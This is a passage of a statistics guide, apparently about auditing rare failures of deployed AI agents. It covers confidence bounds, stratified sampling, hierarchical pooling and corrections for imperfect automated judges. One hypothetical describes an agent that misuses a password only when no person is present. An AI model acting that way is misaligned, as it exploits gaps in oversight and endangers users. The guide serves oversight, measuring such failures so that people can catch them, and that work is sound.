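Wilson intervals are better for describing failure rates, for example in a chart of all strata. Their coverage is close to 95%, and they are slightly narrower for most samples with failures. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which measures how often language models show certain protective behaviours, uses Wilson intervals because many behaviours appeared in none or all of the 30 replies per test condition. For 0 of 30, the interval is 0% to 11.4%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that models give, uses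 them for the same reason and reports an upper end of 5.6% for 0 of 65.

A report can include both methods if it labels them clearly. Otherwise, a reader who sees a two-sided Wilson interval of 0% to 1.26% beside a one-sided exact bound of 0.99% may think one of them is a mistake.

### The argument against normal approximations in model evaluations

Textbook intervals are common in published tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a larger unseen population and gives formulas for error bars and for comparing two models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites Miller among several recent works that use or recommend the textbook interval. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the interval works well with thousands of questions but underestimates uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred.

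A simulation study measured how often each method's intervals contained the true success rate. It drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. Textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior (all rates equally plausible at the start) contained it about as often as they should at every size.

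In real results from a 20-question test of tool use, some textbook intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

The average shortfall of 2.5 percentage points understates the problem for rare failures. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so most of their simulated systems failed far more often than a deployed agent would. The textbook interval performs worst near 0% and 100%. At a true rate of 1%, its coverage was 80% even with 300 transcripts.

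Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but point out that nobody can give a general sample size above which they do. The alternatives are about as easy to calculate and no worse for large samples. They answer the objection that a Bayesian result depends on the prior by saying that a uniform prior lets the data determine the interval. When they generated data from rates that didn't match this prior, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but the difference shrank quickly with more data. Their slowest method took 0.2 seconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

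With no failures, the uniform prior gives nearly the same one-sided upper bound as Clopper–Pearson. The prior has the effect of adding one clean transcript, so its bound for 0 of 302 equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for 0 of 303. The suggested two-sided interval always has a lower end above zero, even when every transcript is clean, so a lower end above zero isn't evidence that failures occur.

Bowyer and colleagues are more pessimistic than Anglin about clustered data, such as several questions on one text or several sessions from one account. In their simulations, the standard correction for clustering still gave poor coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters did well. Anglin found that using the effective sample size fixed most of the problem. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the strength of the clustering, since the correlation within clusters averaged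 about 0.6 in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations and 0.1 in Anglin's.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also looked for methods suited to fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo cautions that a Bayesian method designed for comparing two models on the same small test becomes less reliable above about 125 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. An exact bound doesn't need this cut-off, because 39.3% for 0 of 6 is a valid bound, though too high to be of much use.

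### Small strata with a known number of sessions

The binomial distribution treats each transcript as a draw from an endless supply, while the *hypergeometric distribution* takes the size of the stratum into account. If *M* of the *N* sessions in a stratum contain a failure, the chance that a random sample of *n* has none is:

(*N* − *M*)/*N* × (*N* − *M* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … , with *n* factors

The upper bound is the largest *M* for which this chance is at least 5%. In the invented product, the plan with a floor takes 302 transcripts from the 2,000 unattended-sensitive sessions. The chance that all 302 are clean is 5.2% if 18 of the 2,000 sessions are failures and 4.4% if 19 are. A clean sample therefore gives a bound of 18 / 2,000 = 0.90%, slightly tighter than the binomial bound of 0.99%. If the sample contains failures, the bound is the largest *M* that gives at least a 5% chance of that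 many failures or fewer.

The gain is greater when the reviewer reads a large share of the stratum. The table shows the bounds for a stratum of 400 sessions when every sampled transcript is clean.

| Transcripts read | Binomial bound | Hypergeometric bound | Failing sessions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.50% | 10 |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.00% | 4 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.50% | 2 |
| 350 | 0.85% | 0.25% | 1 |
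| 400 | 0.75% | 0% | 0 |

Like a complete review, the hypergeometric bound describes only the sessions that took place, so a prediction about next month needs the binomial bound.

The hypergeometric bound needs very few assumptions. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, call an interval "honest" if it has the stated coverage for every possible set of outcomes, even if the outcomes depend on one another. The hypergeometric bound is honest in this sense because its coverage depends only on the random draw. The bound for a stratum therefore holds even if failures cluster in a few accounts or a single week.

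Cheng and colleagues also show why very fine strata are a problem. In their example, an evaluator wants the average success rate over 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, or 4,400 runs in total. If the five runs of each task always agreed, one run per task would give the exact answer. But the evaluator couldn't know that they agreed from one run per task, and the paper proves that any valid interval would have to stay wide. Cheng and colleagues therefore use part of the budget for second runs of randomly chosen tasks, to see how often two runs disagree. With 1,100 runs, this gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

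A reviewer who divides traffic into hundreds of strata and draws one transcript from each may get a very good overall estimate, but can't estimate the variance within each stratum, because the formula divides by *n*ₕ − 1, which is zero for a single transcript. Estimating that variance takes at least two transcripts per stratum, and far more if failures are rare.

### The overall rate across strata

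Since strata without failures add nothing to the estimated variance of the overall rate, its textbook interval can be much too narrow.

In another invented example, a product has 80,000 routine sessions and 20,000 unattended ones. The reviewer reads 200 of each and finds no failures in the routine sessions and 4 in the unattended ones. The estimated overall rate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, and the textbook interval runs from 0.01% to 0.79%. The overall rate could still be above 1%, because the one-sided upper bound for 0 of 200 is 1.49%, and a rate that high in the routine sessions would by itself bring the overall rate to 1.2%.

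The textbook interval often fails in this situation. If the true failure rates are 0.5% for routine sessions and 2% for unattended ones, the overall rate is 0.8%. The 200 routine transcripts then have a 37% chance of containing no failures. When they contain none, the interval misses the true overall rate unless the unattended sample contains at least five failures. About 23% of samples have no routine failures and fewer than five unattended ones.

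The *Korn–Graubard adjustment*, a method from survey statistics, applies Clopper–Pearson to a weighted estimate. (The US health agency described earlier uses it for the exact intervals in its publication rules.) The calculation has three steps:

1. Calculate the effective sample size, *n*\* = p̂(1 − p̂) / variance, where p̂ is the weighted estimate.
2. Multiply *n*\* by p̂ to get an effective number of failures, which need not be whole.
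3. Use both numbers in the Clopper–Pearson formula.

In surveys that sample whole areas or households, statisticians also reduce *n*\* to allow for a variance estimated from few areas.

In the example, *n*\* is 0.004 × 0.996 / 0.0000039, or about 1,020, although the reviewer read only 400 transcripts. It is inflated because the routine stratum contributed no variance. Statisticians therefore usually cap *n*\* at the actual sample size. With the cap, there are 1.6 effective failures in 400 transcripts, and the interval is 0.03% to 1.6%. Without it, the upper end would be 1.0%.

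*Stratified Wilson intervals* start from a Wilson interval for each stratum, which has a positive width even with no failures. One simple version multiplies the distance from each stratum's estimate to the upper end of its interval by the stratum's share of traffic. It then squares these weighted distances, adds them up, takes the square root and adds the result to the overall estimate. In the example, the weighted distances are 1.51 points for routine sessions and 0.61 for unattended ones, which combine to 1.62. The upper end is therefore 0.4% + 1.62% = 2.0%.

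The most cautious method computes an exact interval for each stratum and adds up the weighted endpoints. To keep the total error rate at or below 5%, each of the two intervals is allowed a 2.5% chance of missing its stratum's true rate. The combined interval then has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rates are, because it can miss the overall rate only if at least one stratum's interval misses.

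| Method (two-sided 95%) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.01% to 0.79% |
| Korn–Graubard, capped | 0.03% to 1.6% |
| Stratified Wilson | 0.16% to 2.0% |
| Sum of exact stratum intervals | 0.09% to 2.8% |

The sum is wide because it allows both strata to have their worst plausible rates at the same time, which is unlikely. Stratified Wilson is a reasonable compromise for describing the traffic. The sum is safer if a developer wants to claim that the overall rate is below a threshold, because neither of the two middle methods guarantees its coverage.

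### When every stratum is clean

If no stratum contains a failure, *n*\* is undefined, and replacing it with the actual sample size, as the health agency does, can give a bound that is too low. If all 3,000 transcripts from the invented product were clean, this substitution would give a one-sided bound of 0.10%. Suppose the true overall rate was exactly 0.10% and all the failures were in approved-routine sessions, where each transcript represents 614 sessions. The reviewer would still find no failures in the 3,000 transcripts about 20% of the time.

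When no stratum has a failure, an exact bound on the overall failure rate is tighter than the sum of separate bounds for each stratum. It is the highest overall rate that would still give a 5% chance of drawing 3,000 clean transcripts. The worst case puts every failure in the stratum where each transcript represents the most sessions, which here is approved-routine. That stratum has 70% of the traffic and 1,140 transcripts, so the bound is 0.7 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,140)) = 0.18%. Adding separate exact bounds for the six strata, each with a sixth of the 5% error, would give 0.62%.

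This calculation also helps check the sampling plan. The bound is about three times the largest value of *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ, so the reviewer can lower it only by reading more transcripts from the stratum where each one represents the most sessions. Reading all 2,000 unattended-sensitive sessions would not change the bound.

### A test in which the observed variance was zero

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models detect money laundering in simulated bank transactions, and some of its strata showed no variation. One of its two test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. Running a model on all of them would be expensive, so the paper keeps every illicit transaction and every legitimate one that looks especially suspicious. It divides the rest into three strata of about 340,000 transactions and samples 713 from each.

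Some models flagged every sampled transaction in a stratum as illicit. The usual formula then gives zero variance, as though the model had certainly flagged all 340,000 transactions in the stratum. Nitarach and colleagues therefore use hypergeometric intervals for the number of flagged transactions in each stratum. With three strata and five runs, each model has 15 intervals, and each interval is allowed a fifteenth of the 5% error. For each run, they add the lower ends across the strata, do the same for the upper ends, and convert the two totals into scores. They then average these scores over the five runs.

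The resulting intervals have nonzero width even when the model treats every sampled transaction the same way. If it flags all 713, the interval still allows for about 0.9% of the stratum, or roughly 3,000 transactions, to have gone unflagged. Likewise, if it flags none of them, it may still have raised about 3,000 false alarms across the stratum.

The method was tested on conventional classifiers whose results on the full test sets were already known. The test drew 500 samples for each setting and calculated intervals for F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of illicit transactions caught. The intervals contained the true score in 99.6% to 100% of samples, but they were wide, averaging 27 to 55 percentage points for the main method.

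In one setting, the estimates had practically no error, but the intervals were still 55 points wide on average. Most of this width came from three strata where the classifier raised hardly any false alarms, which made the estimates accurate. But 713 transactions per stratum were too few to rule out 3,000 false alarms in each, a large number when the test set contains only 1,251 illicit transactions.

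In the same setting, simple random sampling of the legitimate transactions had a larger typical error, at 6.8 points, but narrower intervals, at 40 points. It had only one large stratum, so it didn't have to divide the sample or the permitted error three ways. In an audit that adds up exact bounds, using more strata can likewise improve the estimate of the overall rate but raise the bound on it.

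## Can a small stratum borrow information from the others?

Under proportional allocation, the reviewer of the invented product reads only six unattended-sensitive transcripts. If all six are clean, the exact upper bound on that stratum's failure rate is 39%. The reviewer has also read 2,994 transcripts of the same agent from the other five strata. If the agent rarely failed in those, a 39% failure rate in the sixth seems unlikely, but the exact bound does not use that evidence.

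Estimating each stratum's failure rate from its own transcripts alone is called *no pooling*. *Complete pooling* merges all the strata, which assumes that they share one failure rate. *Partial pooling* treats each stratum's rate as a draw from a common distribution and uses all the strata to estimate that distribution. The fewer transcripts a stratum has, the further its estimate moves towards the average across strata. Models of this kind are called hierarchical or multilevel.

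### The beta-binomial model

The simplest hierarchical model for failure rates has two levels. Within a stratum with failure rate *p*, the number of failures *k* in *n* transcripts follows a binomial distribution. Across strata, the rates follow a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which serves as the prior for each stratum. After the reviewer has read the transcripts, the distribution for that stratum's rate becomes:

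Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*)

The prior therefore works like *a* + *b* extra transcripts, of which *a* are failures. The new estimate is (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*). This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the stratum's own rate, with a weight of *n* / (*a* + *b* + *n*) on the stratum's rate.

The prior counts as more transcripts when the strata are more alike. An analyst can choose the *a* and *b* that best fit the counts from all strata, an approach called empirical Bayes. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on *a* and *b* as well, so the result reflects uncertainty about them. The documentation for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, covers the beta version and another that uses a normal distribution for the log-odds of success.

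### What six clean transcripts add

Suppose the prior is Beta(0.5, 99.5), which has a mean of 0.5% and counts as much as 100 transcripts. Before anyone reads a transcript from the small stratum, the 95% upper bound is 1.9%. After six clean transcripts, the distribution is Beta(0.5, 105.5) and the bound falls to 1.8%.

Nearly all of the drop from 39% to 1.8% comes from the prior. Someone who started with the Jeffreys prior and read 99 clean transcripts would arrive at this prior, Beta(0.5, 99.5), so the reviewer is in effect adding 99 imagined clean transcripts to six real ones.

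The result depends heavily on which prior the reviewer chooses:

| Prior | Worth in transcripts | Mean | Upper bound before reading | Upper bound after 0 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 10 | 5% | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 50 | 1% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Beta(0.5, 99.5) | 100 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Beta(3, 97) | 100 | 3% | 6.2% | 5.9% |

None of these bounds is below the 1% threshold. A prior with a mean of 0.5% would need a weight equal to nearly 700 transcripts for six clean transcripts to give a bound below 1%.

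If the prior is right, the true rate lies within a pooled bound with 95% probability. Unlike an exact bound, though, a pooled bound doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for any particular stratum. With the Beta(0.5, 99.5) prior, 92 clean transcripts bring the bound below 1%, compared with 299 for the exact method. But a stratum whose true rate is exactly 1% would produce 92 clean transcripts 40% of the time.

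### Small-area estimation

Survey statisticians have long had to produce figures for places where they interviewed few people, and they call this problem small-area estimation. Their standard model dates from 1979, when Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used it to estimate incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants. The Fay–Herriot model predicts each area's value from *covariates*, which are known facts about the area, and combines the prediction with the area's own survey estimate. The survey estimate gets this weight:

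σ² / (σ² + *d*)

Here σ² is the between-area variance that the covariates don't explain, and *d* is the sampling variance of the area's own estimate. A noisy estimate has a large *d*, so the prediction gets more weight.

The model works badly for strata without failures. The textbook variance of a clean sample is zero, so *d* is zero, the stratum's own estimate of 0% gets all the weight, and the stratum borrows nothing in the case where borrowing matters most. Working with logarithms is also a problem, because zero has no logarithm. In *Small-Area Estimation based on Survey Data from a Left-Censored Fay-Herriot Model*, Slud and Maiti (2005) describe how a US Census Bureau poverty programme discarded counties whose samples contained no poor children. They propose keeping such counties in the model as censored observations, known only to lie below some limit. An auditor who discarded clean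 strata would overestimate the average failure rate. The beta-binomial model avoids both problems because it uses the counts directly.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification* suits traffic that can be divided in several ways at once. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, fit a multilevel model to a yes-or-no outcome in many small cells and then weight each cell by its size in the population. The model allows many more cells than the raw data could support. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied it to national polls before the US elections of 1988 and 1992, with cells defined by state, region and demographic group. They could check their estimates against the actual result in each state, which auditors of AI systems can rarely do.

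For an agent, the model could be:

log-odds of failure = baseline + autonomy effect + context effect + size effect + the cell's own deviation

The developer of the invented product could then keep the original 60 cells instead of merging them into six strata. Every unattended session would help estimate the effect of autonomy, and every sensitive session the effect of context. Under the failure rates guessed earlier for allocation, sensitive sessions fail 1.5 times as often as routine ones under approval (0.3% and 0.2%) and 2.5 times as often under auto-approval (1% and 0.4%). The typical ratio is about 1.9 and unattended-routine sessions fail 1% of the time, so the model would predict a rate of about 1.9% for unattended-sensitive ones, more than three times the simple average of the other five strata (0.58%). A prior with this higher mean, still worth 100 transcripts, gives an upper bound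 of 4.3% after six clean transcripts.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Hierarchical models have recently become more common in AI evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on them, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Mixed models, which include partial pooling, gave estimates similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. NIST notes that mixed models need more assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data.

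The UK AI Security Institute has released software for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But their worked example, a comparison of two models, has between 257 and 3,498 questions in each group, and pooling changes little with that much data. For one group of 1,000 coding questions, the pooled interval is 34% to 40%, the same as the textbook interval for a score of 37%.

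An auditor should also be careful about copying the priors from these examples. The prior for the spread between groups favours values of about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. If the average failure rate were 0.5%, a spread of 0.1 would mean nearly all strata had rates between 0.4% and 0.6%. Six transcripts are too few to override such a prior, although thousands of answers can, as in one example where the two groups ended up at 47% and 84%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating priors openly and checking what results they imply before fitting the model.

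The benefit of pooling also depends on the number of groups. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, used beta distributions to predict a model's results over 60 attempts at each task from five attempts. The average error fell from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4 for a set of 3,600 science questions, and from 12.9 to 4.8 for a collection of 30-task mathematics tests, although the two sets of tests also differed in the models used and the difficulty of the tasks. Direct estimates were more accurate once there were enough attempts to calculate the result without extrapolating. Six strata are far fewer than 30 tasks, so they provide little information about how much strata usually differ.

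The study closest to an audit is Kawano, Li and Parker's *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). They applied Fay–Herriot models to two datasets in which every outcome was known, so they could compare their estimates with the truth. The first dataset contained a language model's answers to 9,324 questions of 34 types, and they sampled about 27 answers per type. Pooling alone barely reduced the typical error from 8.2 percentage points. Adding the questions' known difficulty and a hierarchy of question types reduced it to 5.9 points, with most of the improvement coming from difficulty.

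The second dataset contained 68,371 responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, in 63 groups defined by model and type of conversation. The covariates were a judge's scores and features of the conversation such as response length. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, the average interval width fell from 15 points to 7.

These results are encouraging for the use of covariates such as autonomy and context, but neither dataset was about rare failures. Groups in the second dataset averaged about 108 sampled ratings, and Kawano and colleagues warn that the model's normal approximation is weakest in the smallest groups.

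### When the small stratum is the unusual one

The reviewer examines unattended-sensitive sessions separately because they may fail more often than the others. But simple partial pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets one stratum apart from the rest. It therefore pulls its estimate for these sessions towards the average, even though the reviewer wants to detect a difference.

If the true rate in the small stratum is 3%, as the developer of the invented product guessed, six transcripts will all be clean 83% of the time. When they are, the reviewer who uses the Beta(0.5, 99.5) prior reports an upper bound of 1.8%, so the supposed 95% bound is below the true rate in 83% of samples.

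Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, show that this is true of pooled intervals in general. If the model is right, such intervals have 95% coverage on average across areas, but coverage can be close to zero in an area far from the average. According to their formula, when the sampling error is as large as the spread between areas, coverage is 99% for an average area, 78% for an area two standard deviations from the average, and 41% for an area three away. Kawano and colleagues found coverage of 93% to 95% in their first dataset, but they also averaged over all the groups, so their result doesn't show that the most unusual group was covered.

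The classic argument for pooling also concerns total error. Efron and Morris (1975) discuss an estimator that moves several estimates towards guessed values. If there are six estimates with equal normal errors and the guesses are exactly right, the total expected squared error is a third of what it would be without pooling. The total is lower even if the guesses are wrong, but the error in one stratum can grow, and an auditor may care most about that stratum.

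### How far the problem can be repaired

Covariates help if the small stratum is unusual for reasons that also appear in other strata. In the example above, adding them raised the predicted rate from 0.58% to 1.9%. But they can't predict a failure that requires both conditions, such as an agent that misuses a password only when nobody is present to stop it. Only transcripts from unattended-sensitive sessions could reveal such a failure.

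The auditor could also pool only similar strata. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reliability model that pools results within each subject domain but keeps the domains independent. In the invented product, pooling only the sensitive strata would leave each one just two others to borrow information from.

A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to unusual rates, so a sample that conflicts with the group can outweigh the prior. For example, the reviewer could give 90% of the weight to Beta(0.5, 99.5) and 10% to a uniform prior. If two of the six transcripts contain failures, the estimate is then about 35%, compared with 2.4% under Beta(0.5, 99.5) alone. But if all six are clean, the upper bound rises only from 1.8% to about 2.1%, because a clean sample doesn't conflict with a low average. At a true rate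 of 3%, six transcripts would include two or more failures about 1% of the time, so the heavy tail would rarely help.

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with several plausible priors, as in the table above. It shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, but not which prior is right. The choice of strata used to build the prior also matters. If the five larger strata had exactly the failure rates the developer guessed, a beta prior with the same mean and spread would carry as much weight as about 380 transcripts. Including the sixth stratum, with a 3% failure rate, would reduce that to about 90. A prior built without the unusual stratum therefore gives too little probability to other strata being unusual.

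Cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, can help choose between pooled and unpooled models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, used it to choose a model that pooled results across tasks. But cross-validation measures accuracy mainly where data are plentiful, and six clean transcripts can hardly distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 3%.

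Some confidence intervals borrow information from other groups and still keep their coverage in every group. Yu and Hoff (2016) present a method for this in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, which Burris and Hoff extend. The method uses the other groups to decide how to divide the permitted 5% error between the two ends of an interval. The intervals are narrower on average if the groups are alike, and their coverage stays at 95% even if the groups differ, provided the sampling errors are normal.

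This doesn't help with a one-sided bound on a clean sample, because a one-sided bound has no error to divide. A stratum with a true failure rate of 30% produces six clean transcripts 12% of the time, so a rule that reported a bound below 30% for six clean transcripts would be wrong more than 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, no rule with its prior fixed in advance can report a bound below 39.3% for six clean transcripts and still have 95% coverage at every true rate.

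The auditor should therefore report the prior and both the pooled and unpooled bounds, so that readers can see how much the lower figure depends on the other strata. The pooled estimate still helps the auditor decide where to read more transcripts, but it is weak evidence that the stratum is safe.

Reading more transcripts makes the prior matter less. If the reviewer reads 302 unattended-sensitive transcripts and 9 contain failures, the estimated rate is 3.0% without pooling and 2.4% with the Beta(0.5, 99.5) prior. The one-sided 95% lower bounds are 1.6% and 1.3%, so either analysis would show that the stratum's failure rate exceeds the 1% threshold.

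## How do an automated judge's errors change the interval?

Every bound so far assumes that the reviewer labelled each transcript correctly. An automated judge costs far less per transcript than a person, so the developer of the invented product could have one label all 1,000,000 sessions, including all 2,000 unattended-sensitive ones. That would remove the sampling error but not the judge's mistakes, and when failures are rare, the judge's error rate can be higher than the failure rate the developer wants to measure.

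A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of clean transcripts that it flags. (Some papers report *specificity* instead, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.)

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2%, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. Of the 1,000,000 sessions, 2,000 contain a failure, and the judge flags 1,800 of them. It also flags 4,990 of the 998,000 clean sessions. In total it flags 6,790 sessions, or 0.68%, which is more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of those sessions contain a failure.

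Judging more transcripts narrows the interval around 0.68%, not 0.2%. A typical 95% interval for the flagged share is 0.39% to 0.97% with 3,000 judged transcripts and 0.63% to 0.73% with 100,000. With all 1,000,000 judged, the developer knows the flagged share is exactly 0.68%.

A judge's errors can also make a system look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. False positives and missed failures cancel out when they are equally frequent, which for this judge happens at a true failure rate of 4.8%. Near a 1% threshold, false positives therefore have the larger effect.

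### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows both error rates, recovering the true rate takes a little algebra. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *q* the share of transcripts that the judge flags. The flags consist of caught failures and false alarms:

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

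*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.679% − 0.5%) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.2%, as it should be.

In practice the developer has to estimate *s* and *f* by having people check some of the judge's labels. Suppose people check 400 clean transcripts and find that the judge flagged 2 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.5%, which matches the true rate, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. Using the lower end gives a corrected failure rate of 0.69%, and using the upper end gives −1.3%, which the developer would have to report as zero. So even with every session judged and the sensitivity known exactly, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 0.69%.

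Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, here rewritten for failures:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of transcripts the judge labels, *m*₀ is the number of clean transcripts that people check and *m*₁ is the number of failures they check. Judging more transcripts shrinks only the first term, so once *n* is very large, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the human checks.

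For rare failures, nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the false-positive rate. To estimate the 0.2% rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would need to check about 24,000 clean transcripts. Without the judge, they could label a simple random sample of about 7,700 transcripts, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise for the same amount of human work. Lee and colleagues find that the correction beats human labels alone only for certain combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity.

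The correction is more useful for an upper bound. False positives can only raise the flagged share, so a cautious developer can assume there are none, which makes the true rate at most *q* / *s*. Suppose people confirm that the judge caught 18 of 20 known failures. The one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 71.7%, so the true rate is at most 0.679% / 0.717 = 0.95%, just below the 1% threshold.

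Finding the 20 failures is difficult because, at a true rate of 0.2%, people would have to read about 10,000 random transcripts. A developer will probably take the failures from prepared tests or past incidents instead. The correction allows this, because sensitivity doesn't depend on how common failures are in the set. But it assumes that the judge catches failures in deployment as often as it catches the collected ones, and failures that somebody has already noticed may be easier to catch.

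### Error rates in long and unattended sessions

A judge's error rate measured on all traffic mostly reflects the largest strata. In the invented product, 94% of sessions are either approved by a person or auto-approved and routine, and the judge's error rate may be quite different on the other 6%.

Session length alone can change the false-positive rate. If a judge wrongly flags one step in 10,000, it will flag 0.1% of clean sessions with 10 steps but 2% of those with 200. Sensitivity may also fall in long sessions, because the judge can miss one harmful command among hundreds of ordinary ones.

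Using the overall error rates for such a stratum can produce mistakes in both directions:

- The true failure rate is 0.2%, but the judge's false-positive rate in this stratum is 2% instead of 0.5%. The judge flags 2.2% of sessions, and the correction gives 1.9%. A good system appears to exceed the 1% threshold.
- The true failure rate is 1.5%, but the judge catches only 45% of failures in this stratum instead of 90%. The judge flags 1.2% of sessions, and the correction gives 0.75%. A bad system appears to meet the threshold.

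The same problem arises when a developer releases a new model and keeps using error rates measured on the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify sharing one set of checked labels across models rather than doing it by default. It also recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and stating which sources of randomness the final interval covers.

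Measuring the judge's error rates separately in every stratum takes many reviews. Checking 400 clean transcripts in each of the six strata would use 2,400 of the 3,000 reviews. Even then, if the judge wrongly flagged 2 of the 400 in each stratum, the interval for each false-positive rate would run from 0.06% to 1.8%. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because a stratum may contain very few failures. If 0.2% of the 2,000 unattended-sensitive sessions fail, there are only four failures to test the judge on.

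These reviews can also bound a stratum's failure rate without the judge. If people draw transcripts at random from the stratum and find no failures in the first 299, they can conclude that its failure rate is below 1%. In a small stratum, checking the judge takes about as much work as having people measure the failure rate directly.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. The judge labels every transcript, people label a random part of them, and the average difference between the two labels in that part corrects the judge's overall average:

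estimate = judge's average over all transcripts + average of (human label − judge's label) over the checked ones

Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge flags 0.68% of all sessions. People read a random 3,000 of them and find 6 failures, while the judge flagged 20 of the same 3,000. The human label minus the judge's label averages −14 / 3,000, or −0.47 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 0.68% gives a corrected failure rate of 0.21%. This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the checked transcripts are a random sample and the human labels are correct.

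A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the judge and the people disagree on 0.52% of transcripts, although only 0.2% contain a failure. The disagreements therefore vary more than the failures, so the 95% margin of error is 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.16 if the developer counted only the failures that people found.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies all the judge's labels by a number λ, which the analyst estimates from the data:

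estimate = λ × judge's average over all transcripts + average of (human label − λ × judge's label)

PPI++ is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. The best λ in the example is about 0.26, which gives a margin of 0.14 points. In large samples, PPI++ with a well-chosen λ is at least as precise as human labels alone.

The stratified version comes from Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They point out that a judge may be good at checking an answer about the capital of France but poor at deciding whether advice on cooking a hamburger is acceptable. Their estimator calculates a separate correction in each stratum, with its own λ, and weights the results by the strata's shares of the traffic:

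estimate = Σ *W*ₕ × [λₕ × judge's average in stratum *h* + average of (human label − λₕ × judge's label) in stratum *h*]

Fisch and colleagues prove that, for an average such as a failure rate, their method's large-sample variance is no greater than that of PPI++. They report considerably narrower intervals than either PPI++ or human labels alone, and expect the largest improvement where the judge's accuracy differs between strata.

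In a simulated example from glide's *Stratified data*, a tutorial for a statistics library, a judge underestimates how often an assistant invents facts, and the error is worst in Asia. The true rate is 8.4%. The judge's labels for 4,400 conversations give an interval of 3.3% to 4.5%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. With 400 human labels, the interval is 4.5% to 9.5%. Stratified PPI++ narrows it to 5.0% to 9.0%, which is equivalent to having 603 human labels.

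The simulated failure rates were 5% to 12%. The benefit shrinks as failures get rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the flags. The table shows this for the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The last column uses the large-sample formula for PPI++ and assumes unlimited judged transcripts.

| True failure rate | Share of flags that are real | Effective sample size of 3,000 human labels |
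|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 15,400 |
| 1% | 65% | 7,100 |
| 0.2% | 27% | 3,900 |
| 0.02% | 3% | 3,100 |

### Which transcripts should people label?

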